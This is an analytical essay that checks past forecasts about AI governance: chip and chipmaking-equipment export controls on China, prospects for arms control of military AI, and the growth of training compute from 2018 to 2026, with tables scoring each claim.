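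Chipmaking equipment seemed easier to control because it is bulky, rare and easy to define. Only a few dozen of ASML's best machines left the factory each year, so a stolen or smuggled one would be hard to hide. In what he called a preliminary analysis, Khan predicted that without foreign lithography, deposition and etching machines, China's own production would eventually fall back to the 90-nanometre generation at best, although SMIC could already make 14-nanometre chips. He also thought China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade because it lacked engineers with hands-on experience, which he considered a worse problem than a lack of money or blueprints. Khan and Flynn (2020) used the same reasoning in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* to argue that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all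 refused to sell equipment, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories.

Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips, at least until controls on equipment were in place. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When American rules kept Intel from supplying its processors, Chinese engineers used a local design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost the income and a Chinese competitor gained experience. The example shows that a state can replace foreign chips in one prestigious project where cost hardly matters. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies could replace hundreds of thousands of them.

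The order mattered because the aim was to keep China buying AI chips. If China had to import them, exporters could refuse particular users, such as the police or the army, and keep the revenue from other sales. Chinese developers could still buy chips and train models, so the plan would keep a source of pressure without immediately slowing Chinese AI. Other groups in Washington backed the main recommendation, which was to control equipment. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists among them the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and the Center for a New American Security.

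### What the hardware view left open

Hwang expected training to keep needing a lot of computation but gave no growth rate, and training costs at the time varied widely. Khan put the cost of a leading system such as AlphaZero in the tens of millions of dollars, even with AI chips, while GPT-2 cost less than a hundredth of that. If leading models had stayed as cheap as GPT-2, chip controls would have prevented hardly anyone from training them, while inconveniencing many people.

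Better algorithms could also have weakened the controls. Hwang cited methods that learn from a few examples or reuse knowledge from another task, and warned that hardware's usefulness for governance "may not be permanent". He added that restrictions might hasten this, because developers who cannot get chips have the strongest reason to find ways to do without them. The hardware view therefore depended on the computing needs of the best models growing faster than algorithms could reduce them.

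Finally, governments had to act together. American controls already covered some lithography machines, but CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* found that they did not cover graphics chips and that officials had mostly approved licences. Cooperation would be expensive for companies. Khan estimated that ASML got 15% of its revenue from China, Nikon 28%, and Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker, 30%. He warned that companies might move abroad to escape the rules, as some had done because of American controls on satellites, and that China might retaliate. He suggested that if the Netherlands refused to join, the United States and Japan could restrict the other machines that a chip factory needs.

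### The claims to check

The forecasts about denying equipment assume that all three supplier states take part, so a partial or late embargo would only partly test them. Flynn's warning about chip controls applies when a government restricts chips first, so restricting chips and equipment together would not clearly test it. Khan's forecast about lithography runs until the end of 2029.

| Claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
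|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing stays concentrated because of economies of scale | *Slowing Moore's Law* | Many new companies make leading chips |
| The most sophisticated models come from a few well-funded data centres | Hwang | Small groups regularly train frontier models on modest hardware |
| Inference spreads to ordinary devices | Hwang | Useful models run only in large data centres |
| Computing power replaces data in some fields, to the benefit of companies rich in chips | Hwang | Companies with data but few chips overtake them in those fields |
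| Hardware is easier to monitor and control than software or data | Hwang | Chips evade controls as easily as files do |
| Rivalry over AI largely becomes rivalry over the chip supply chain | Hwang | The United States and China compete over AI but leave the chip trade alone |
| Controls on chip-making equipment constrain who can make cutting-edge AI chips | Flynn | A country under strict controls makes them in quantity anyway |
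| Controlling chips before equipment leads the target country to make its own | Flynn | A government controls chips first and no substitutes appear |
| China does not build a competitive lithography industry by the end of 2029 | Khan | Chinese lithography machines compete with ASML's or Nikon's before then |
| Without foreign equipment, China's chipmaking eventually falls back to 90 nanometres at best | Khan | Chinese factories keep making newer generations after losing access |
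| If all three supplier states deny equipment, China can hardly develop or maintain advanced factories | Khan and Flynn | China expands advanced production despite a joint embargo |

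## The view that some limits on AI would be possible

Some writers thought that nobody could control AI as a whole, whether through code or chips, but that states could still limit some military uses. They expected the outcome to depend on which use a treaty covered and whether rival governments wanted the limit.

In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that treaties might be able to limit some applications of AI. He accepted most premises of the software view and thought governments probably could not stop AI from spreading, "at least given the shape of AI technology today". He compared arms control for all of AI to arms control for industrialisation. But governments did sign treaties on particular industrial weapons in the late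 19th and early 20th centuries, with mixed results, and he saw these as a precedent.

### Why some weapons bans have lasted

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre compared successful and failed attempts to ban weapons. Bans tended to last when a weapon seemed horrible, armies had little need of it and few governments had to cooperate. The rule also had to be clear, and each side had to be able to tell whether the other was keeping it. Lamberth and Scharre later grouped such conditions under desirability and feasibility. They counted a weapon as horrible if it caused inhumane injuries or destabilised relations between states.

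The limit on poison gas in the Second World War met several of these conditions. Any soldier could understand "no gas", whereas a rule allowing some gas would have led to arguments about how much and where. Gas was also awkward to use, since the wind could blow it back and troops carried masks. Germany and Britain both had large stocks but kept them off the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate. Neither had to trust the other, because a gas attack would have been obvious.

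The submarine rules of the 1930s required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. This meant surfacing, which gave up the surprise that made submarines useful, and the main naval powers soon abandoned the rule. Bans can also fail when violations are hard to detect. The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans them but provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a large weapons programme.

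A ban on the armed quadcopters in the 2015 open letter, which find and kill people without an operator, had mixed prospects under Scharre's conditions. "Machines may not choose whom to kill" is a simple rule, but it is unclear whether it covers a drone that follows a target its operator picked ten seconds earlier. Scharre thought armies needed autonomy most against missiles and aircraft that move too fast for human reactions, so he thought a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people had better prospects than a general one. That judgement could change if armies routinely jammed each other's radios, because a drone that needs no radio link would keep flying. Mutual restraint would be harder than with gas, since small states and armed groups could build the drones too. Checking compliance would be hardest, because a permitted drone and a banned one might differ only in their software.

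A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch would be just as hard to check, but it would apply to only nine states, and few of them would gain much by breaking it.

### The campaigners' precedents

Campaigners wanted states to act before an arms race made a ban harder. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) reported that many AI experts feared a race had already begun. She cited the Pentagon's 2017 budget request of $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons.

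The campaigners' main evidence was that states had already given up other weapons. Nearly every state has joined the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and states agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The laser ban was the closest model because it came early and let armies keep using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

The obvious objection is that armies could do without the chemical and biological weapons they gave up. Gas hampers the attacker as well as the defender, disease can infect the side that released it, and armies have many other ways to disable a soldier. But autonomy could make almost any weapon faster or easier to use in large numbers. States renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which supports the objection.

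Campaigners could reply that a weapon useful in the next battle may still leave a great power worse off. If autonomous weapons became as cheap as the 2015 letter predicted, armies that already dominated with aircraft and missiles would, by developing them, be giving poorer rivals and terrorists a new weapon. Before President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, scientists had similarly argued that a country with nuclear weapons had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that others could copy. A weapon's military value also grows as armies build units and tactics around it, so the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University still urges states to act before that happens.

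I find this reply more convincing for great powers than for smaller states that fear them. Most states banned anti-personnel mines even though they were useful, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they wanted mines for defence against Russia.

Tom Simpson, who doubted that a ban on weapons people could build in a basement would hold, also questioned the moral argument for one. He agreed that the world would be better if these weapons never existed, but argued that the same is true of war, and that a country may still prepare for war until everyone has given it up. He made an exception for weapons that are wrong in themselves, such as bullets designed to cause undue suffering, and assumed that autonomous weapons were not among them. Many campaigners rejected that assumption because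 they thought a machine should never decide to kill a person.

Simpson read the letter as asking Western governments, universities and companies to impose a ban on themselves, and he called for domestic and international arms control instead. His argument is strong against one side giving up the weapons alone, but weaker against a treaty that also binds rivals, which the letter's organisers said they wanted from the UN. The dispute therefore depends on whether such a treaty would work for cheap weapons.

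### Maas's lessons from nuclear weapons

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen, compared AI with nuclear weapons. The objection about usefulness doesn't apply to this comparison, since governments plainly value nuclear weapons. Maas rejected a simple transfer of nuclear policy to AI but drew three lessons from the nuclear record. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists him among the writers who thought software would be hard to verify and therefore looked to norms, openness between states and networks of experts.

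Maas argued that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building a shared expectation of restraint into treaties and institutions. A government that seeks the weapon then risks sanctions and damage to its reputation, and it needs the weapon less if its neighbours abstain. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Norms weren't the only reason, since many countries relied on American protection and suppliers restricted the materials for a bomb. Norms also did little to restrain countries that already had the bomb. According to Conn, the United States and Russia had over 70,000 nuclear weapons between them at the peak.

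His second lesson was that organised groups of experts, which political scientists call epistemic communities, can get arms control started. In the 1960s American scientists and strategists argued that missile defences would make both superpowers less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through them. Neither government wanted a limit at first, and Soviet leaders saw defence as obviously good. American and Soviet scientists discussed the problem at private meetings, and the experts gave both governments a reason to want a limit. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and it lasted until the United States withdrew 30 years later.

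McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that AI experts were as well placed as nuclear scientists on government programmes had been, because AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests. He still credited them with helping to bring about the first binding US safety rules for AI in October 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that contained the rules.

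In the last lesson, Maas warned that many military uses of AI would remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in some complex systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and problems spread before operators can intervene. Maas also predicted that promises of "meaningful human control" would be largely inadequate.

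Scharre gave military and laboratory evidence that people do not always catch a machine's mistakes. In 2003 the highly automated American Patriot air defence system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents, although people were supervising it. In a simulated fire, participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after researchers had told them it was broken. People do sometimes catch them, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Scharre worried that people would be less likely to show such scepticism towards a more complex and opaque system.

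Maas's warning poses a problem for the campaigners because the 2015 letter based its proposed limit on meaningful human control. Every army could comply with a treaty based on that limit and still have serious accidents.

### Accidents as a shared interest

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued for cooperation between rivals because of the danger of accidents. He said military superiority does not guarantee security, because armed forces that compete for it adopt complex new technologies that they may fail to control. A pathogen, computer virus or AI system that one country releases by mistake can harm others, so each country has a reason to care about safety in its rivals' laboratories. Danzig recommended shared reporting systems, contingency plans, norms and treaties, and states could agree to many of these without giving up weapons.

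Scharre made a similar argument by comparing automated warfare with stock trading. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive the US stock market down nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast, but no outside authority can pause a war. Scharre therefore wanted states to build their own limits into military systems. Armies have a selfish reason to do this, because they want their weapons to obey them.

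But armies also want to field new systems first, which gives them a reason to skimp on testing. Testing is harder for armies than for car makers. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on public roads by 2019, but armies rarely see the conditions their systems will meet in war. Helping a rival with safety can also reveal secrets. Hatz cites a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required more trust for this reason. Danzig's case therefore seems strongest for simple measures, such as warning a rival about an accident, and weaker for sharing the methods that make an AI system reliable.

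### Dafoe's open questions about a race

Dafoe was concerned with a larger contest, the race to build advanced AI itself. If being ahead brings great military or economic gains, competitors have a reason to sacrifice safety for speed. He thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asked whether this was true in general. If it is, openness could add to the danger by shrinking that margin, and Dafoe thought leaders in a dangerous race should arguably try to keep their capabilities from spreading. He left open whether closing off research would preserve a lead and how well a leader could judge its rivals' progress.

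To avoid or end a race, states could rely on informal norms, sign agreements or set up an institution. Dafoe called an international agency that sets safety standards "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". A stronger agency could also carry out inspections and rule on violations, leaving punishment to states, or could enforce the rules itself. The strongest version would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected that plan, which looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. Dafoe did not predict that great powers would give up enough power for such an agency, but asked what might make that plausible.

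He was more hopeful about governments' motives than about verification. He thought governments might come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to everyone's survival, and in August 2018 he considered China and the West fairly cooperative compared with rivals in other arms races. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, an essay on military AI, recommended starting with principles and standards but said binding norms would eventually be necessary.

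### The claims to check

Most of these writers said what could happen if governments acted, so the table lists each condition separately.

| Claim | Who made it | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms can slow the spread of military AI | Maas | States build the norms into treaties or institutions | The weapons spread just as fast afterwards |
| Organised experts can help start arms control | Maas | Experts organise and reach the governments concerned | Governments repeatedly ignore them |
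| Many military AI systems stay prone to accidents despite human control | Maas | Armies use such systems | Years of wide use bring hardly any serious accidents |
| Governments can't keep AI as a whole from spreading | Scharre | AI stays as open and commercial as in 2019 | Governments keep general AI capabilities within a few countries for years |
| States can limit some military uses of AI | Scharre | The use meets his conditions for a lasting ban | Such limits repeatedly fail anyway |
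| An early ban on autonomous weapons can hold, as the laser ban has | Campaigners | Major powers join before they depend on the weapons | They join and then field the weapons |
| A ban might hold for high-end autonomous weapons but not for cheap ones | Simpson | States adopt a ban covering both | The ban keeps cheap weapons out of use, or fails for high-end ones too |
| An international agency for AI safety standards is feasible | Dafoe | Governments make a serious attempt to create one | The attempt fails because major powers stay out |
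| Cooperation is likelier if rivals see a strong shared interest and trust each other | Dafoe | Shared interest or trust increases | Cooperation does not become more common |
| Rival states share an interest in preventing accidents that can support agreements | Danzig | Governments recognise the danger | They still refuse even simple safety measures |

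## Whether the most capable AI kept needing more hardware

Hwang's case for controlling AI through chips depended on how fast AI's hardware needs would grow, but he gave no growth rate. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published one in *AI and Compute* in May 2018, two months after his paper appeared, and forecasters argued over their number for years.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. For networks described in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they based the estimate on the number of chips and the length of the training run, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their top speed. They aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the actual figure.

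Amodei and Hernandez measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, took about 1,860 in 2017. That is roughly 300,000 times more, or eighteen doublings in five years. Amodei and Hernandez put the doubling time at 3.4 months (they first published 3.5). OpenAI later added older systems and found that the doubling time had been about two years from 1959 to 2012.

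Better chips explained only part of the growth. Most of it came from researchers learning to split training across more chips and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most large results used one to eight graphics chips. By 2016 they used 10 to 100, and adding more helped little until new techniques, such as processing far more examples at once, raised the limit. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for "several more years", since the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They gave no end date, and wrote only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

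Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, made a bolder prediction, telling members of a House committee that OpenAI expected the growth to last another five years, even without any new kind of hardware.

### Carey's limit

Carey replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (July 2018) that the trend would soon become unaffordable. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the trial runs before the final one. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

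Carey then estimated the most that anyone could pay. For a company he assumed $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Costs would climb from $10 million to $20 billion in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and to $200 billion in five or six. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend might last three or four years longer. The resulting range was 3.5 to 10 years, so the trend would have to end between early 2022 and mid-2028. He called these upper bounds and said the trend might end sooner.

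Carey calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this small error means that costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and the limits arrive three to six months earlier, which doesn't affect the argument.

### The pause and the 2022 revisions

The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. A LessWrong post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021), counted about ten doublings in the size of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the next three years. The largest run its author could find, for OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, not quite twice as many as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

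The finding depended partly on how people read a DeepMind blog post. DeepMind wrote that it trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, for 14 days with 16 of Google's AI chips for each agent. One reader took this to mean that all 600 agents trained for 14 days and got 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would put AlphaStar roughly on the trend. The post that reported the finding used DeepMind's later paper, which describes 12 agents training for 44 days, and gave about a tenth of that. A commenter then corrected the figure to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The lower figures seem much more plausible, but the fortyfold range shows how rough these estimates can be.

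In early 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues re-estimated the trend from a larger set of models. They found that training compute doubled about every six months, or closer to every ten months for the largest models.

In January 2022 CSET published a paper with the same title as OpenAI's. In it, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, forecast that the 3.4-month trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and thought it might already have done so. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date. They gave three reasons for a slowdown:

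- **Cost.** On the trend, the largest run would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if the price of computation halved every two years, that would only delay the date to May 2027.
- **Chip supply.** By the end of 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.
- **Coordination.** The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so developers split each model across many chips, which then spend much of their time waiting for each other's results.

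Lohn and Musser concluded that progress would have to come mainly from more efficient algorithms and hardware and from narrower applications, "rather than massive increases in compute usage".

They were right about the 3.4-month trend but wrong about what would replace it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Spending per run grew about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before. Together, those two rates account for nearly all of the fivefold growth. At that rate, the price of computation falls tenfold about every six years, well within Carey's range of 4 to 12.

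### The forecasts worked through

If compute starts at $C_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it reaches

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The table starts both lines in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months for five years gives 17.6 doublings, which multiplies compute by about 200,000. Doubling every six months over the same period gives ten doublings, which multiplies it by about 1,000.

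| Date | 3.4-month doubling | 6-month doubling | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | GPT-4, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| July 2025 | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Grok 4, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but released it in March 2023. The largest model published in 2022, Google's PaLM, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. So in the five years Brockman had in mind, the compute used to train the largest published model grew about 125-fold rather than 200,000-fold. At the cloud price Lohn and Musser used, about $450 per petaflop/s-day, a run that followed the 3.4-month doubling trend would have cost around $170 billion in late 2022, close to the most that Carey thought the US government could pay.

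The six-month line is also too high, by about eight times in 2022 and fifteen times in 2025. It reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in mid-2022, but Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that level was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Most of this error comes from the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large run for its time and the pause came right after it. From AlexNet to Grok 4, compute grew about a billion times, which is thirty doublings in just under 13 years, or one every five months. A 2018 forecast that left out AlphaGo Zero and fitted a slower line to the other systems would have been more accurate.

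Grok 4, also an xAI model, had the largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary, but a larger one may exist. Many developers no longer publish enough detail to estimate a model's training compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI infers it from the model's performance, which is much less reliable.

Carey also calculated when the trend would pass the computation needed to simulate 18 years of human brain activity. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and he expected the trend, if it lasted, to get there within 3.5 years, by early 2022. Grok 4 used almost 6 million in 2025, so even the slower growth reached levels that had looked extreme in 2018. Estimates of what such a simulation needs differ by a factor of several hundred billion, which makes the comparison a poor guide to how close Grok 4 is to a human mind.

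### What developers spend

No known training run has come near Carey's limits. Poleg's chart uses Epoch AI's data and counts only the share of hardware costs that falls within each run. The most expensive run it shows cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times more than GPT-4's but less than a twentieth of $20 billion. The record cost has therefore only about doubled each year since GPT-4, more slowly than Epoch AI's average of 3.5 times a year. Missing figures for recent models may explain some of the gap.

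Carey's $10 million included trial runs, though, so it is fairer to compare it with everything a developer spends on computing to develop its models. Epoch AI reported a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. These sums cover several models and many failed experiments, but they are already a sizeable fraction of $20 billion.

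Total computing budgets, which also cover serving customers, have grown rapidly. In May 2026 Brockman testified in court that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Rooprai, 2026, *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest cloud companies were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez cited the world's $1 trillion hardware budget as a limit that was still far off.

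Carey's limits were too low because he based them on 2018 budgets and assumed a broadly similar economy. He said that very large gains from AI could justify continued investment, but he considered that an extreme scenario. Developers are now planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

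Chip supply may stop this growth sooner. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, while the compute of the largest training runs grows about 5 times, so the largest run's share of new chips roughly doubles each year. That share still has room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the one-third utilisation that Amodei and Hernandez assumed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in under two weeks.

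The limit on run length is a more immediate constraint. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but developers can't keep lengthening them, because a run that lasts too long produces a model that is out of date on release. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

These budgets bear out Hwang's forecast that the most sophisticated models would come from a few well-funded places. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covered five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI's computing power had grown about seventeenfold in two years. Chinese developers with fewer chips have come close to the frontier, but they are also well funded and have large clusters.

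### Data or compute

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's operations in China, took a different view from Hwang. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that once a company had enough computing power and competent engineers, the amount of data it held would decide how good its AI was. He expected this to favour China, because Chinese companies collected more data about what people bought, where they went and how they paid. Hwang expected that in some fields computation could substitute for data through simulation and self-play.

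At first, neither view seemed quite right. The best models after 2019 were language models trained on enormous amounts of human text, so computation hadn't replaced data. But most of that text came from the public internet, and anyone with enough chips could use it. Records of purchases and taxi rides, the data Lee had in mind, were of little use for training a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic had far fewer users than Google, Facebook or the big Chinese platforms when they started training large models, yet both reached the frontier. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers also found that larger models need more data to train well. Developers therefore needed both compute and data, but few companies could afford enough compute.

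Hwang's forecast looked better from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a coding task, and training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt uses computation and supplies an example that no person had to write. Developers also use models to write ordinary training text, known as synthetic data.

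Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models trained without reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because data, chips and engineering also improved. But OpenAI put the extra compute for GPT-5 into this later stage of training, evidently because the returns were better there.

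The technique differs somewhat from what Hwang described. He named capital markets, advertising auctions and military drones as likely places for computation to displace data. Mathematics and programming turned out to matter more, because their answers are much easier to check than to find. He was right that the substitution would be uneven. No program can reliably grade a diplomatic letter or a diagnosis whose outcome is years away, so human examples and judgement still matter there. Data could also become scarcer again if developers run out of new public text, which would strengthen Lee's argument.

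### Whether better algorithms made up for fewer chips

The main objection to the hardware view is that researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. According to Lohn and Musser, matching AlexNet in 2018 took a twenty-fifth of the computation it had taken in 2012, a halving every 15 or 16 months. Language models improved faster. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

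If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance still halves every eight months, better algorithms make each unit of compute about 2.8 times as productive every year. Developers also use five times as much compute each year, so effective compute grows about fourteenfold. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for roughly three-fifths of that growth and algorithms for the rest. A developer with no access to new chips could therefore keep improving for some time, but would fall behind a rival who had both new chips and better algorithms.

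Developers also did not buy less hardware when old tasks came to need less compute, because they used the savings to train better models. The clearest example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Google researchers trained it in 2017 with 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used. GPT-3, which uses the same basic design, took about 40,000 times as much compute as the 2017 model.

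Some of the best systems stayed cheap to train. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, transformed its field after a few weeks of training on 16 of Google's AI chips, probably for tens of thousands of dollars. In 2022 Lohn and Musser saw it as a possible sign of where AI was going. Chip controls would not stop a project of that size, so the hardware view was much weaker for specialised scientific systems than for general ones.

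The strongest recent counterexample is GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI trained it with less compute. Epoch AI gives two reasons. OpenAI got more for its money from post-training, the stage after a model learns from a large body of text, and it couldn't yet expand that stage to use as much compute as GPT-4.5's whole training run. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still rose. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly attributes the pause in larger text-training runs to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to use them. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

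Developers also need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments to see which ideas work at scale. A company with few chips can use published discoveries but tests fewer ideas of its own. This is probably why Hwang's worry that better algorithms would make hardware less useful for governance has not come true at the frontier. It remains a serious worry for older capabilities, which get cheaper to match every year.

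### The verdicts

The OpenAI forecast gets partial credit under the scoring rule for predicting the right direction, but it missed by a very large margin. Carey's claim holds if "the trend" means the 3.4-month doubling. If it means any growth much faster than Moore's law, his 2028 deadline has not arrived.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The growth in training compute continues at the 2012–2018 rate for several years | Amodei and Hernandez; Brockman, who said five years | Held in part: growth continued, but more slowly and after a three-year pause |
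| The 3.4-month trend lasts 3.5 to 10 years at most | Carey | Held, although it ended long before anyone reached his spending limits |
| A single experiment costs a company at most $20 billion, or a government $200 billion | Carey | Untested: the most expensive known run cost under $1 billion |
| The 3.4-month trend breaks by early 2025 | Lohn and Musser | Held |
| Progress comes to depend on efficiency rather than massive increases in compute | Lohn and Musser | Failed: compute has grown about fivefold a year |
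| Data becomes the decisive input | Lee | Failed for frontier models, untested for narrower commercial products |
| Computing power replaces data in some fields, to the benefit of companies rich in chips | Hwang | Held, mainly in mathematics and programming |
| The most sophisticated models come from a few well-funded data centres | Hwang | Held |

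## Whether control of chips held rivals back

Because the most capable models kept needing more compute, a country that could not buy enough AI chips should have struggled to train them. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Four years later, Chinese developers release models roughly half a year behind the best American ones, and China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Critics of the controls tend to cite the models and supporters cite the compute, so they can disagree about whether the policy worked even when they agree on nearly every number.

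### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is the usual unit for comparing AI chips, does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, well above the 2022 threshold of 4,800. An exporter needs a licence to sell a restricted chip to China. Under a "presumption of denial" officials refuse almost every application, while under "case-by-case review" they judge each sale separately.

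Manufacturers can also design chips to stay under a threshold. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on one of its chips, left the arithmetic speed unchanged and sold the slowed version to China as the H800. In October 2023 officials dropped the data-exchange test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that China legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips in 2024, most of them weakened to fit the rules.

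American rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government can therefore bar TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, from making AI chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

Equipment controls also need the Netherlands and Japan to take part. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, and in 2023 both countries restricted some less advanced machines. China's main foundry, SMIC, has to print its finest patterns on older immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs.

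### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

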